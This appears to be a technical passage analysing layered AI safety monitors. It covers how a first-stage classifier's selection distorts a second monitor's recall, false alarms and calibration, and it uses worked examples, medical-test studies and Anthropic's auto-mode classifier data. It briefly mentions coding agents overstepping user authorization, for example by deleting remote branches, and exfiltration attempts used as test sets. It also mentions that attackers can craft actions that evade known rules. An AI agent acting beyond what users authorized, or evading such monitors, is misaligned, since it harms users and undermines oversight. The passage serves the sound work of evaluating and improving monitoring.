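An invented example shows how selection affects monitor scores. Two monitors score every item. On both, harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacks have the same spread, with a mean of 2.5 on the first monitor and 3 on the second. Within each class, the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, so a harmless item that scores high on one monitor tends to score above average on the other. Under an escalation rule, stage one sends the highest-scoring 5% of harmless items to stage two, which puts its threshold at 1.645. At that threshold, it also sends 80% of attacks.

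When both monitors' scores have the same spread, selection shifts the average second score by the correlation times the shift in the average first score. Harmless items that pass have an average first score of 2.06, so their average second score rises from 0 to 0.6 × 2.06 = 1.24. The threshold is below the average first score for attacks, so selection removes only the low end. Their average first score rises by 0.34 and their average second score by 0.21, to 3.21. The gap between the classes on the second monitor shrinks from 3 to 1.97. For any correlation ρ, the gap is about 3 − 1.72ρ, so it would stay at 3 if the monitors were uncorrelated.

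The loss of separation also shows in AUROC, the probability that a random attack outscores a random harmless item. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. For normal scores,

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(sum of the two variances)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On all traffic this gives Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. Selection also narrows the spread of the second scores, to a variance of 0.69 for harmless items and 0.85 for attacks, and the result is Φ(1.97/√1.54) = 0.944. This second figure is an approximation, because it treats the selected scores as normal when selection has skewed them slightly. Correcting for the skew changes it by only about 0.001.

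The next table adds the error rates at a fixed threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of all harmless items. The last column shows the rates if stage one instead blocks everything above 1.645 and passes on the rest. A real blocking stage would use a stricter threshold, but keeping 1.645 makes the comparison easier.

| Second monitor | All traffic | After escalation | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
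| Mean score, harmless items | 0 | 1.24 | −0.07 |
| Mean score, attacks | 3 | 3.21 | 2.15 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 75% | 83% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 9.5% | 0.6% |

The monitor separates attacks from harmless items less well under either rule. After escalation, the attacks it receives are slightly easier to classify than before, but the harmless items are much harder. After blocking, the harmless items have barely changed, but the remaining attacks are the ones that scored low at stage one. A developer who saw only a drop in AUROC could not tell which of these changes had caused it.

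Escalation produces what Elie and Coste call a spectrum bias. A flag from the second monitor multiplies the odds of an attack by 75 on all traffic, but by only about 9 on the items escalated to it. After blocking, a flag raises the odds about as much as it does on all traffic, but a clearance lowers them less, multiplying them by 0.58 instead of 0.25.

None of this means that the monitor has deteriorated or that the cascade is a mistake. Stage one has already removed 95% of the harmless items, most of which were easy to classify.

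### A fixed detection limit

One could object that something about the monitor must have stayed the same, and that developers ought to report that instead. Kendall and colleagues hold that the true characteristic of a test is its threshold of detectability, the level of disease above which it gives a positive result. On this view, recall is only the share of cases in some population above that level. Feinstein had already suggested that a test may respond to a certain level of bodily derangement, which most people with symptoms have reached and many without symptoms have not.

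The objection is correct within its scope, and it does not contradict the spectrum effect, because a limit can be a property of the test alone while recall depends on both the test and the population. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of recall is incomplete unless it specifies the population.

A known limit would let developers predict conditional rates without measuring them. Suppose all attacks lie on a single scale of detectability and each monitor flags everything above its own limit. A developer who knew the limits and the distribution of attacks on the scale could calculate any monitor's recall at any point in any cascade. The second monitor's recall on the attacks passed to it would be its stand-alone recall divided by that of the first if it had the higher limit, and 100% if it had the lower one. Kendall and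 colleagues get their 80% figure by this kind of division. The swab finds 68% of culture-positive cases among people seeking care, Xpert finds about 85%, and 68/85 is 80%.

Tuberculosis tests that look for bacteria in the airways nearly share a scale, because their results depend largely on the number of bacteria. Monitors for language models have no such shared scale, since the simple probe that missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts and the language model that missed 6% of them cannot be responding to the same quantity. The false positive rate also needs its own scale, because harmless items trigger a monitor for reasons, such as a sensitive topic, that are unrelated to how detectable an attack is.

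A weaker version of the idea is practical. Developers can measure a monitor's rates separately for each kind of attack and each kind of harmless item, then weight them by the shares that the first stage passes on. This gives the right answer if the items within each kind are about equally hard, or if what makes some items harder for one monitor doesn't affect the other. The two-score example meets neither condition. It has only one kind of attack and one kind of harmless item, so reweighting would predict no change, but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. Finer categories would reduce the error, but developers can measure how much remains only by scoring the items that the first stage passes on.

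## When the stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying the stand-alone error rates of two monitors gives the error rate of the cascade only if their errors are unrelated. If stage one flags 2% of harmless items and stage two flags 0.2%, multiplication would predict false alarms on 0.004% of harmless items under an escalation rule, which requires both monitors to flag an item. In the traffic example, multiplying underestimates the false alarms by a factor of 14.

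### Product plus covariance

Let f₁ and f₂ be the stand-alone false positive rates, and let f₂|₁ be stage two's conditional rate, measured on the harmless items that stage one passed on. Under an escalation rule, the end-to-end false positive rate is

F = f₁ × f₂|₁ = f₁f₂ + c.

The first form is exact by definition, because f₂|₁ is the share of stage one's false alarms that stage two repeats. The second form uses the stand-alone rate instead and needs a correction, c. This is the covariance of the two monitors' flags among harmless items, meaning the rate at which both flag the same item minus the rate expected if their flags were unrelated. Recall has the same form, with its own covariance among attacks:

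R = r₁ × r₂|₁ = r₁r₂ + c′.

Fanshawe and colleagues credit this way of writing joint test results to a 1985 paper by Vacek. For harmless items, the covariance equals the correlation ρ between the two monitors' flags multiplied by √(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)). For attacks, the monitors' recalls replace f₁ and f₂ in this expression. The covariance has an upper limit because the cascade cannot flag more harmless items than either monitor flags alone.

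Under a blocking rule, the cascade misses an attack only if both stages miss it, so the covariance adds to the misses:

1 − R = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c′.

These formulas require both monitors to judge the same input, but some safeguards rewrite the prompt or add to it, so the next one reads something different. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, estimated a false refusal rate of 60% for a stack of seven safeguards from measurements of each one alone, but the assembled stack had a rate of 83%.

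### Stage two of the traffic example

In the example of a million exchanges, suppose stage two flags 99% of blatant attacks, 60% of disguised ones, 5% of sensitive harmless exchanges and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Suppose also that the two stages' errors are unrelated within each of the four kinds.

If stage two ran on all traffic, it would flag 1,980 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, or 0.198%. Under the escalation rule, it receives 21,799 of these and flags 610, or 2.8% of what it receives. Those 610 are the cascade's false alarms, 0.061% of harmless traffic. Multiplying the two stages' stand-alone false-alarm rates, 2.18% and 0.198%, gives 0.0043%, or 43 false alarms.

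The errors are related overall, even though they are unrelated within each kind, because both monitors have trouble with sensitive exchanges. If one kind makes up a share w of the harmless items and another kind makes up the rest, then

c = w(1 − w) × (gap between stage one's rates on the two kinds) × (gap between stage two's rates).

Here c is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.59 × 0.049, or 0.057%, which is nearly all of the 0.061%. Of the 610 false alarms, 600 come from sensitive exchanges. If either monitor flagged sensitive and ordinary exchanges at the same rate, its gap would be zero, and multiplying the two monitors' rates would give the right answer.

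Medical statisticians have studied this mechanism as a missing covariate, an unrecorded trait that affects both tests. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring the resulting dependence generally causes little bias, even when the trait has a moderate effect. The effect is much larger in the traffic example, where a sensitive topic makes a false alarm 60 times as likely at stage one and 50 times as likely at stage two.

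Yet the correlation between the two monitors' flags on harmless exchanges is only 0.087, which most people would call negligible. Dividing F by f₁f₂ shows why it matters so much:

F / f₁f₂ = 1 + ρ√((1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) / (f₁f₂)).

The square root is about 150 for these false positive rates but only 0.23 for the two recalls. Even a much higher correlation of 0.30 among attacks therefore raises the cascade's recall only from the predicted 66% to 71%. Multiplying the stages' rates is least reliable for false alarms because developers set false positive rates very low.

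The next table gives the results under all three routing rules, with stage two run alone for comparison.

| | Stage two alone | Escalation | Blocking | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that stage two receives | 100 | 79.4 | 50 | 29.4 |
| Stage two's recall on them | 83% | 89% | 69% | 75% |
| Stage two's false positive rate on what it receives | 0.20% | 2.8% | 0.20% | 2.8% |
| End-to-end recall | 83% | 71% | 85% | 72% |
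| End-to-end false positive rate | 0.20% | 0.061% | 0.20% | 0.063% |

Under the escalation rule, stage two catches a larger share of the attacks it receives than it would on all traffic, but the cascade as a whole catches a smaller share. The cascade misses 29.2 attacks on average. Stage one clears 20.6 of them, so they never reach stage two and are not included in its 89% catch rate.

Under the blocking rule, stage two's recall falls to 69% because most of the attacks that reach it are disguised. The cascade still catches more attacks than stage two alone, but it misses 15, while multiplying the stages' stand-alone miss rates would predict 8.

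The error also affects staffing. A developer who multiplied the stand-alone rates under the escalation rule would expect about 109 flags, 66 of them attacks. The cascade actually produces 681 flags, 71 of them attacks, so reviewers would have about six times the expected work, nearly all of it on false alarms.

Measured rates show a similar pattern. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flags harmless cybersecurity questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares this weakness, flagging 14.1% of the questions and 0.3% of the coding prompts. If such questions made up 2% of harmless traffic and the two monitors' errors were unrelated within each kind of prompt, an escalation rule would produce false alarms on 0.021% of harmless traffic. That is more than four times the 0.0047% obtained by multiplying the monitors' overall false-alarm rates. The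 figure would be higher still if their errors were positively correlated within either kind.

### One test used twice

Errors should overlap most when both stages use the same test. Fanshawe and colleagues publish full counts for one example, the faecal immunochemical test, which looks for traces of blood in stool. Among 1,299 patients without bowel cancer who took the test twice, 129 were positive the first time, 111 the second time and 63 both times. If the errors were unrelated, only about 11 would have been positive twice. The second test's false positive rate was 8.5% among all of these patients and 49% among those with a positive first test. Requiring two positive results would have halved the false alarms, whereas multiplying the two false positive rates would have predicted a reduction of more than 90%.

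The cascade in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to using the same test twice. In the agent's auto mode, a classifier decides whether it may carry out an action, such as running a shell command, that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and read the same prompt up to the final instruction. Stage one must answer yes or no immediately and lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, stage two reasons in writing before deciding.

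Anthropic tested the pipeline on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside. In the overeager actions, the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, for instance by deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The table's last column divides the result for both stages by the result for stage one, which gives stage two's conditional rate.

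| | Stage one | Both stages | Stage two, on what stage one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Recall, real overeager actions | 93.4% | 83% | 89% |
| Recall, synthetic exfiltration | 98.2% | 94.3% | 96% |

Stage two removes about 95% of stage one's false alarms, but it also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions and one in 25 of the exfiltration attempts that stage one had caught.

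The sample of 52 is too small for precise conclusions. A miss rate of 17% means about nine missed actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The conditional recall of 89% depends on the five or so actions that stage one caught and stage two released, and the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 96%. The apparent difference between real overeager actions and synthetic exfiltration may therefore be due to chance.

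Anthropic does not publish stage two's stand-alone rates, so these figures also don't show how far the stages share their mistakes. If stage two alone would flag 4.7% of ordinary tool calls, the two stages' false alarms are unrelated. If it would flag only 0.4%, all its false alarms are actions that stage one also flags. The true rate seems closer to 0.4%, since both stages use the same model and stage two is instructed to take more care, but only testing stage two on all the traffic could confirm this.

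For overeager actions, even the direction of the dependence is uncertain. Stage two's stand-alone recall must be at least 83%, because the cascade cannot catch an action that stage two would allow. It must also be below 93.4%, because Anthropic tuned stage one to have the higher recall on this set. If the two stages' errors were unrelated, stage two's recall would be 89%, which is inside that range.

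Anthropic's account of the misses suggests a common cause. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Both stages read the same user messages, which contain the evidence about consent. The second stage reasons more, so it can correct a hasty judgment, but it can't supply information missing from the transcript.

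### A person behind the classifier

A later Anthropic test does provide enough data to calculate dependence, but between the whole auto-mode pipeline and human reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's actions in coding sessions. Once per session, the organizers replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed.

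So people and auto mode stopped 137 of the same commands, and neither stopped 110. The correlation between their decisions is about 0.09, close to the figure for harmless exchanges in the traffic example. If people had reviewed only the commands that auto mode allowed, as under a blocking rule, they would have stopped 6 of 116, or about 5%. Their stand-alone recall of 13.6% would have overstated their contribution by a factor of more than two.

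Six is a small count, and the testers were not working as a second stage. They saw the dangerous command among dozens of routine prompts, and those who had already answered 50 or more caught it only about 5% of the time. A reviewer who received only a few selected commands might read each one more carefully. The calculation accounts for how selection changes which commands reach the reviewer, but not for any change in the reviewer's attention.

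### Monitors that work differently

If shared methods produce shared errors, combining different kinds of monitor should help. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a monitor should have blocked. The monitors were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

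Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one judge both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Under a blocking rule, the second of two judges would therefore catch only about half of the dangerous actions the first missed, although it catches 89.5% of dangerous actions on its own. A judge placed behind the rules would catch about 91% of what they missed, slightly more than it catches alone.

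Under an escalation rule, the judges' agreement would raise the share of dangerous actions that the pair flags to about 84%, compared with 80% if their errors were unrelated. The drawback would be shared false alarms on harmless actions, which the joint miss rates do not measure.

Yang also found that a monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. On the collection where the pack helped most, all four judges had already caught every action it newly stopped.

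Part of the judges' overlap may arise because some actions are hard for any monitor to recognize. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the correlation to this shared difficulty, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. The remainder does not prove that the judges reason alike, because the measures of difficulty are imperfect.

The near-independence of rules and judges also has limits. On a separate set of actions that the default rules weren't designed for, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones, and their combination with a judge was only about midway between full overlap and independence. The experiment also didn't include an attacker trying to defeat the monitors. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

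The errors that two monitors share on unattacked items may reveal little about whether they will fail together under attack. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.135 between joint errors on unattacked items and joint failures under attack, across 66 pairs of monitors. Reliance on the same source of information predicted joint failures under attack much better (0.746).

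### When a weak first stage improves the result

A weak monitor can also make a strong one more accurate by screening its traffic. In their early work on probes, Cunningham and colleagues used their largest classifier as the second stage and varied the first-stage monitor. Some of these cascades performed slightly better than that classifier alone, even though they did not average the two monitors' scores.

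Under an escalation rule, the first stage can only remove flags that the large classifier would have raised, but adding it can still help the system catch more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the two monitors' errors were uncorrelated, so a lenient first stage removed many more false flags than correct ones. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold to catch more attacks without exceeding the original false positive rate.

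The earlier example of two monitors with normally distributed scores shows how much this depends on correlation. Alone, the stronger monitor has 75% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose a lenient first stage clears the half of harmless items that it scores lowest, along with 0.6% of attacks. If the two monitors' scores are uncorrelated within each class, this removes half of the stronger monitor's false alarms. Lowering the stronger monitor's threshold until it would flag 2% of all harmless items on its own then brings the end-to-end false positive rate back to 1% and raises the cascade's recall to 82%.

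With the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, the gain almost disappears. Nearly all the harmless items that score high on the stronger monitor also score above average on the weaker one, so the first stage removes only about 3% of the false alarms. The cascade's recall stays at 75%.

The improvement came from the harmless items that the first stage screened out, which attackers can't influence. But attackers can look for attacks that the first stage clears, making its losses much larger than those measured on a fixed test set.

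The lower agreement between a probe and a separate classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also suggests that the two complement each other, even though Cunningham and colleagues trained them on the same data distribution. Averaging the probe's scores with a small classifier's reduced successful attacks well below the level of either alone, while averaging the scores of two separate classifiers brought only modest gains.

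However, the agreement was measured on jailbreak attempts, where low correlation is a disadvantage for a strict escalation rule. Anthropic's production system avoids much of this problem by combining the probe's score with the classifier's for every escalated exchange. A high score from the probe can then make up for a doubtful one from the classifier. A developer would need to measure the same correlation on harmless exchanges to know how many false alarms the two stages share.

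The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built also outperformed both of its parts, a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which differ in the attacks they miss. Flash misses 8.7% of attacks that use published jailbreaks, more than three times the probe's rate, but only 20.7% of attacks rewritten as narratives, about half the probe's rate. Consulting Flash on the 8% of items about which the probe was least certain gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

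### Training each stage on what remains

Viola and Jones accounted for dependence between stages when they trained their 2001 face detector. The detector has 38 stages and examines a very large number of small regions in each image, nearly all of them background. An early stage checks two simple patterns of light and dark, which takes about 60 processor instructions. With a lenient threshold, it keeps every face in a validation set and discards 60% of the background. Each later stage receives only the regions that all the previous stages kept.

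Viola and Jones trained each stage on examples that had passed all the earlier stages, just as each stage in use receives only images that have passed the earlier ones. They observed that the second classifier therefore has a harder task than the first, and that deeper stages have higher false positive rates at any given detection rate. This is the same loss of separation as in the two-score example, but in their detector it occurs at every stage.

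They also set targets for each stage. Each new stage had to discard at least a given share of the background it received while losing no more than a given share of the faces, and they added stages until the whole detector met its overall target. Because each rate is conditional on what reaches that stage, multiplying the rates gives the exact overall rate. For example, ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces and 25% of the background they receive will together keep about 90% of the faces and one background region in a million, however strongly their errors are correlated. The correlation does make each later stage harder to build.

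For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues trained both classifiers with their standard pipeline and set the second one's threshold by running it independently on public conversations. Red-teamers then attacked the whole cascade, so its measured robustness reflects any errors the stages share. The second classifier's 0.1% flag rate on the public conversations doesn't reflect shared errors because it was measured on that classifier alone. Multiplying that rate by the share of conversations the first classifier sends to the second would understate the cascade's flag rate if both tend to flag the same conversations.

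## What selection does to the meaning of a score

If stage two in the traffic example screened every exchange, 4.0% of the exchanges it flagged would be attacks. When it screens only escalated exchanges, the figure is 10.4%. The monitor and its threshold are the same in both cases, but a developer who still reads a flag as a 4.0% chance of attack underestimates the danger. The obvious correction, adjusting for the higher prevalence of attacks in escalated traffic, gives 61%, which is far too high.

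### Calibration, ranking and thresholds

A score is calibrated on a population of items if, for every value s that it takes,

P(attack | score = s) = s.

The population is part of the definition, because a score can satisfy this equation on all traffic but not on the traffic that stage one forwards.

A calibrated monitor may be unable to distinguish attacks from harmless exchanges. A monitor that gave every escalated exchange a score of 0.36%, the prevalence of attacks among them, would be perfectly calibrated on those exchanges but have an AUROC of 0.5. Squaring every score of a calibrated monitor would make it miscalibrated but wouldn't change its AUROC, because the exchanges would stay in the same order.

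A well-chosen threshold doesn't require calibrated scores either. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade in which a probe screens every input and a large model rescores some of them. They use held-out data to calibrate the threshold for calling the large model, so that, with 90% confidence, the share of calls stays within a budget. This guarantee holds even though, as they point out, safety probes are poorly calibrated.

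Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of a score. For example, a developer needs the probability of an attack to weigh the harm of missing one against the harm of wrongly blocking a user. Reviewers who only want to open the most suspicious alerts first can work from the order of the scores.

### The odds at a given score

Consider all the items to which stage two gives, or would give, the score s. Stage one passes on some share of the attacks among them and some share of the harmless items. The odds of an attack among the items passed on are therefore

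odds at s in all traffic × P(passed on | attack, s) / P(passed on | harmless, s).

This is the earlier rule for prevalence, applied to the items at one score instead of to all items, and it holds exactly for any routing rule. In the traffic example, stage two either flags an exchange or doesn't, so s can stand for a flag. If stage two saw all traffic, it would flag 83.4 attacks and 1,980 harmless exchanges, so a flagged exchange would have a 4.0% chance of being an attack. Stage one passes on 84.9% of those attacks and 30.8% of those harmless exchanges, which multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.76 and raises the chance to 10.4%.

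How the factor behaves depends on how much the two stages' information overlaps.

### When the score stays calibrated

Selection leaves a score calibrated if the score is the true probability of an attack given everything that stage one's decision depends on. Every item with a score of 0.2 then has the same 20% chance of being an attack, so any subset that stage one picks from these items will also contain about 20% attacks. The two pass rates in the formula are equal, so the factor is 1. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, make the general point that a predictor that gives everyone's true probability is calibrated on every subset of the population.

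Ordinary calibration is a much weaker property. If stage two gave every exchange it flagged a score of 4.0%, those scores would be perfectly calibrated on all traffic. But 4.0% is an average over two groups. Stage one would escalate 681 of the flagged exchanges, of which 10.4% are attacks, and clear the other 1,383, of which 0.9% are attacks. A monitor that took stage one's result into account would score the groups at 10.4% and 0.9%, and both scores would be correct with or without the escalation rule.

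Few cascades are likely to meet this condition. For example, a separate classifier behind a probe never receives the activations that the probe uses.

### When every score shifts by the same factor

Suppose instead that stage one's decision is unrelated to stage two's score, both among attacks and among harmless items. Each group's pass rate is then the same at every score, and the factor is always stage one's likelihood ratio, r/f. In the traffic example this is 79.4% divided by 2.18%, or 36.4. A developer could correct every score by adding the logarithm of 36.4 to the logarithm of its odds (its log-odds).

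For a flag, this correction gives the 61% mentioned above, which is too high because the two stages share false alarms on sensitive exchanges.

### When the shift depends on the score

If the stages' information partly overlaps, the factor varies with the score. In the traffic example, escalation multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.76 for an exchange that stage two flags and by 24 for one that it clears. If stage two screened everything, about one cleared exchange in 60,000 would be an attack, compared with one in 2,500 after escalation. Both factors are below 36.4 because some of stage one's evidence repeats what stage two's result already provides.

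The earlier example of two monitors with normally distributed scores shows the pattern over a whole range. The scores have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, and stage one sends 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless items to stage two.

| Score on the second monitor | Attacks passed on | Harmless items passed on | Factor applied to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.0% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 9.6% | 3.5 |
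| 2 | 63% | 29% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 86% | 58% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 97% | 83% | 1.2 |

If the two monitors' scores were unrelated within each class, the factor would be 16 in every row. Because they are correlated, most harmless items that score 4 on the second monitor also score high enough on the first to pass, so passing adds little evidence at that score. The factor therefore differs between rows, and no single offset can correct all five.

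In this example, a higher score still means a higher chance of attack among escalated items, because the odds of attack in all traffic rise with the score much faster than the factor falls. If the overlap were less regular, the factor could fall faster than the odds rise, and a higher score would then mean a lower chance of attack.

### Training on equal numbers of attacks and harmless items

Scores can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to selection. Developers often train a classifier on data with a far higher proportion of attacks than it will meet in use. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and converted its scores to probabilities by assuming that safe and unsafe examples are equally common.

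A score of 0.9 from such a classifier means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is an attack when attacks and harmless items are equally common. In the escalated traffic of the example, the prior odds are about 1 to 275. If only prevalence differs, the same score means odds of 9 to 275, or a 3% chance of an attack. An escalated item would need a score above 0.996 to be more likely an attack than not. If the monitor screened all traffic, a score of 0.9 would mean about a 0.09% chance of an attack.

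The two errors can occur together. If the developer trained stage two on equal numbers of attacks and harmless exchanges, each drawn at random from all traffic, it would estimate a 99.8% probability that a flagged exchange is an attack. Correcting for the prevalence of attacks in escalated traffic would reduce this to 61%. Overlap between the stages accounts for the remaining drop to 10.4%.

### How well calibrated guard models are

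Researchers have measured the calibration of many guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and responses. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own verdict:

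ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A study of nine guard models on 12 datasets found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for responses, and the study considers anything above 10% poor. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

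The gap remains in newer models. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven held-out datasets and found average errors from 8.8%, for their own model, to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe items but had an error of 13.8%. One of the datasets consists of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, and probably resembles the harmless traffic that a first stage escalates. Nine of the 13 guards had a higher error on this dataset than their own average, including WildGuard, whose error was 23.8% compared with an average of 10.9%.

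The mix of harmful and harmless items affects calibration as much as the kind of item does. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most of both. An average over equal numbers of each obscures this difference. In escalated traffic with one attack in 275 items, the error would be close to 73% if the harmless items were similar to those in the test.

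Hu also found that temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled data, reduced the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so it changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. For the same reason, it can't turn a score of 0.9 into 0.03, which may be the correct probability in escalated traffic. A temperature fitted on a balanced benchmark corrects overconfidence on that benchmark, but not the error caused by a different prevalence in escalated traffic.

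A low calibration error on live traffic can be equally misleading. Suppose stage two in the traffic example scored every flagged exchange at 0.9 and the rest at 0. Its calibration error on all traffic would be only 0.18%, because almost every exchange is harmless and scores 0. On escalated traffic the error would be 2.5%, even though the flags there are more often correct. A developer should therefore also compare scores with outcomes among only the high-scoring items.

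A reasoning monitor may also give almost no intermediate scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Recalibration could assign the right average probability to each of the two values, but it could not recover distinctions that the scores don't contain. A guard that gave a label without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

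These studies all tested guards by themselves on benchmark collections, so they do not measure how much an earlier stage would shift the scores.

### Correcting for prevalence

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard repair for a classifier trained at the wrong prevalence. In terms of odds, it is

corrected odds = odds from the classifier × new prior odds / training prior odds.

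If the new prevalence is unknown, it can be estimated from unlabelled data. The procedure starts with the training prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In tests on three medical datasets, classifiers were trained on equal classes and tested with one class at 20%. For diabetes, the procedure estimated that share at 24.8% and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. Correcting the scores with the true share would have given 78.3%.

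There is less reason to trust the estimate when attacks are rare. On artificial data with a true share of 10%, the lowest tested, the procedure gave 14.7%. An error of 4.7 percentage points would be about 13 times the prevalence of attacks in the example's escalated traffic.

Even a perfect estimate would leave a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, not the items within them. Saerens and colleagues state this as a condition on sampling, which may depend on an item's class but not on its content. A first stage selects on content, so correcting for prevalence is right only when the stages are unrelated within each class, that is, when every score shifts by the same factor.

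*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by treating each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and estimating their new proportions from unlabelled data. The traffic example fits this model exactly, because stage one changes the shares of the four kinds of exchange but not the difficulty within each kind. With the right shares, the corrected probability for a flag would be 10.4%. The method needs a classifier whose output is detailed enough to tell the subclasses apart, and it fails if stage one also selects within them.

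### Refitting on escalated items

A more direct repair is to learn the relation between score and probability from the items that stage one passes on. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, introduced the usual way of doing this, which fits a sigmoid curve to a trained classifier's outputs. With z as the output,

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

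*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case of Platt scaling in which b is zero. The extra parameter lets Platt scaling correct for prevalence as well as overconfidence.

The two-score example shows how well this can work. In all traffic, the log-odds of an attack rise by exactly 3 for each point on the second monitor. Among escalated items, they rise by 2.5 to 2.8 per point over the range in the table. The relationship is nearly linear, so a sigmoid with a slightly lower slope fits it well. Changing only the offset would keep the slope at 3.

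Reviewers would have to label more than 27,000 exchanges from the example's escalated traffic to find 100 attacks. A developer can instead run stage one on a labelled collection, keep only the items it escalates, fit the curve to those and correct for prevalence. The correction is valid here because the attacks and the harmless items have both been through stage one, so only their proportions are wrong. This assumes that the collected attacks and harmless items resemble those in live traffic.

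If the calibration examples don't resemble live traffic, statisticians would normally give more weight to the examples that are more typical of it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this can fail without warning. For three of four safety classifiers, the model that estimated the weights could perfectly separate the calibration examples from the live traffic, so it gave every example the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift where Leong measured the benefit. Stage one's selection doesn't need to be estimated this way, because the developer can run stage one and see which items pass.

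A refitted curve also depends on stage one continuing to select the same mix of inputs. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) studied an image cascade in which a small model passes on the images it is unsure about. It passed on 50.5% of clean images, but only 34% to 39% when the images gradually degraded, although the cascade's accuracy had fallen. The small model's threshold did not change, but the large model received a different selection of images.

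### Giving stage two the first score

If stage one routes items by its score alone, a probability based on both scores stays correct under any threshold at stage one, because the selection depends only on something the probability already takes into account. In the two-score example, the log-odds of an attack are

1.09 × first score + 2.34 × second score − 4.88 + log of the prior odds.

The prior odds are calculated from all traffic, even though the second monitor receives only escalated items. Using the higher prevalence among escalated items would count the evidence from the first stage twice.

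The weights also have to reflect the correlation between the monitors' scores. For an item that scores 2 on the first monitor and 3 on the second, the formula multiplies the odds of an attack by 76. If a developer treated the scores as independent evidence, the weights would be 2.5 and 3, and the factor would be 587.

Simpler ways of merging scores do not estimate this relation. Pona and colleagues consider two: replacing the probe's score with the large model's, and averaging the two scores. In one of their examples, the task is to recognize high-stakes requests, and the input is a routine radiology report on a wrist. The probe correctly scored it 0.05, but the large model scored it nearly 1. Replacement would give almost 1, and averaging would give about 0.53.

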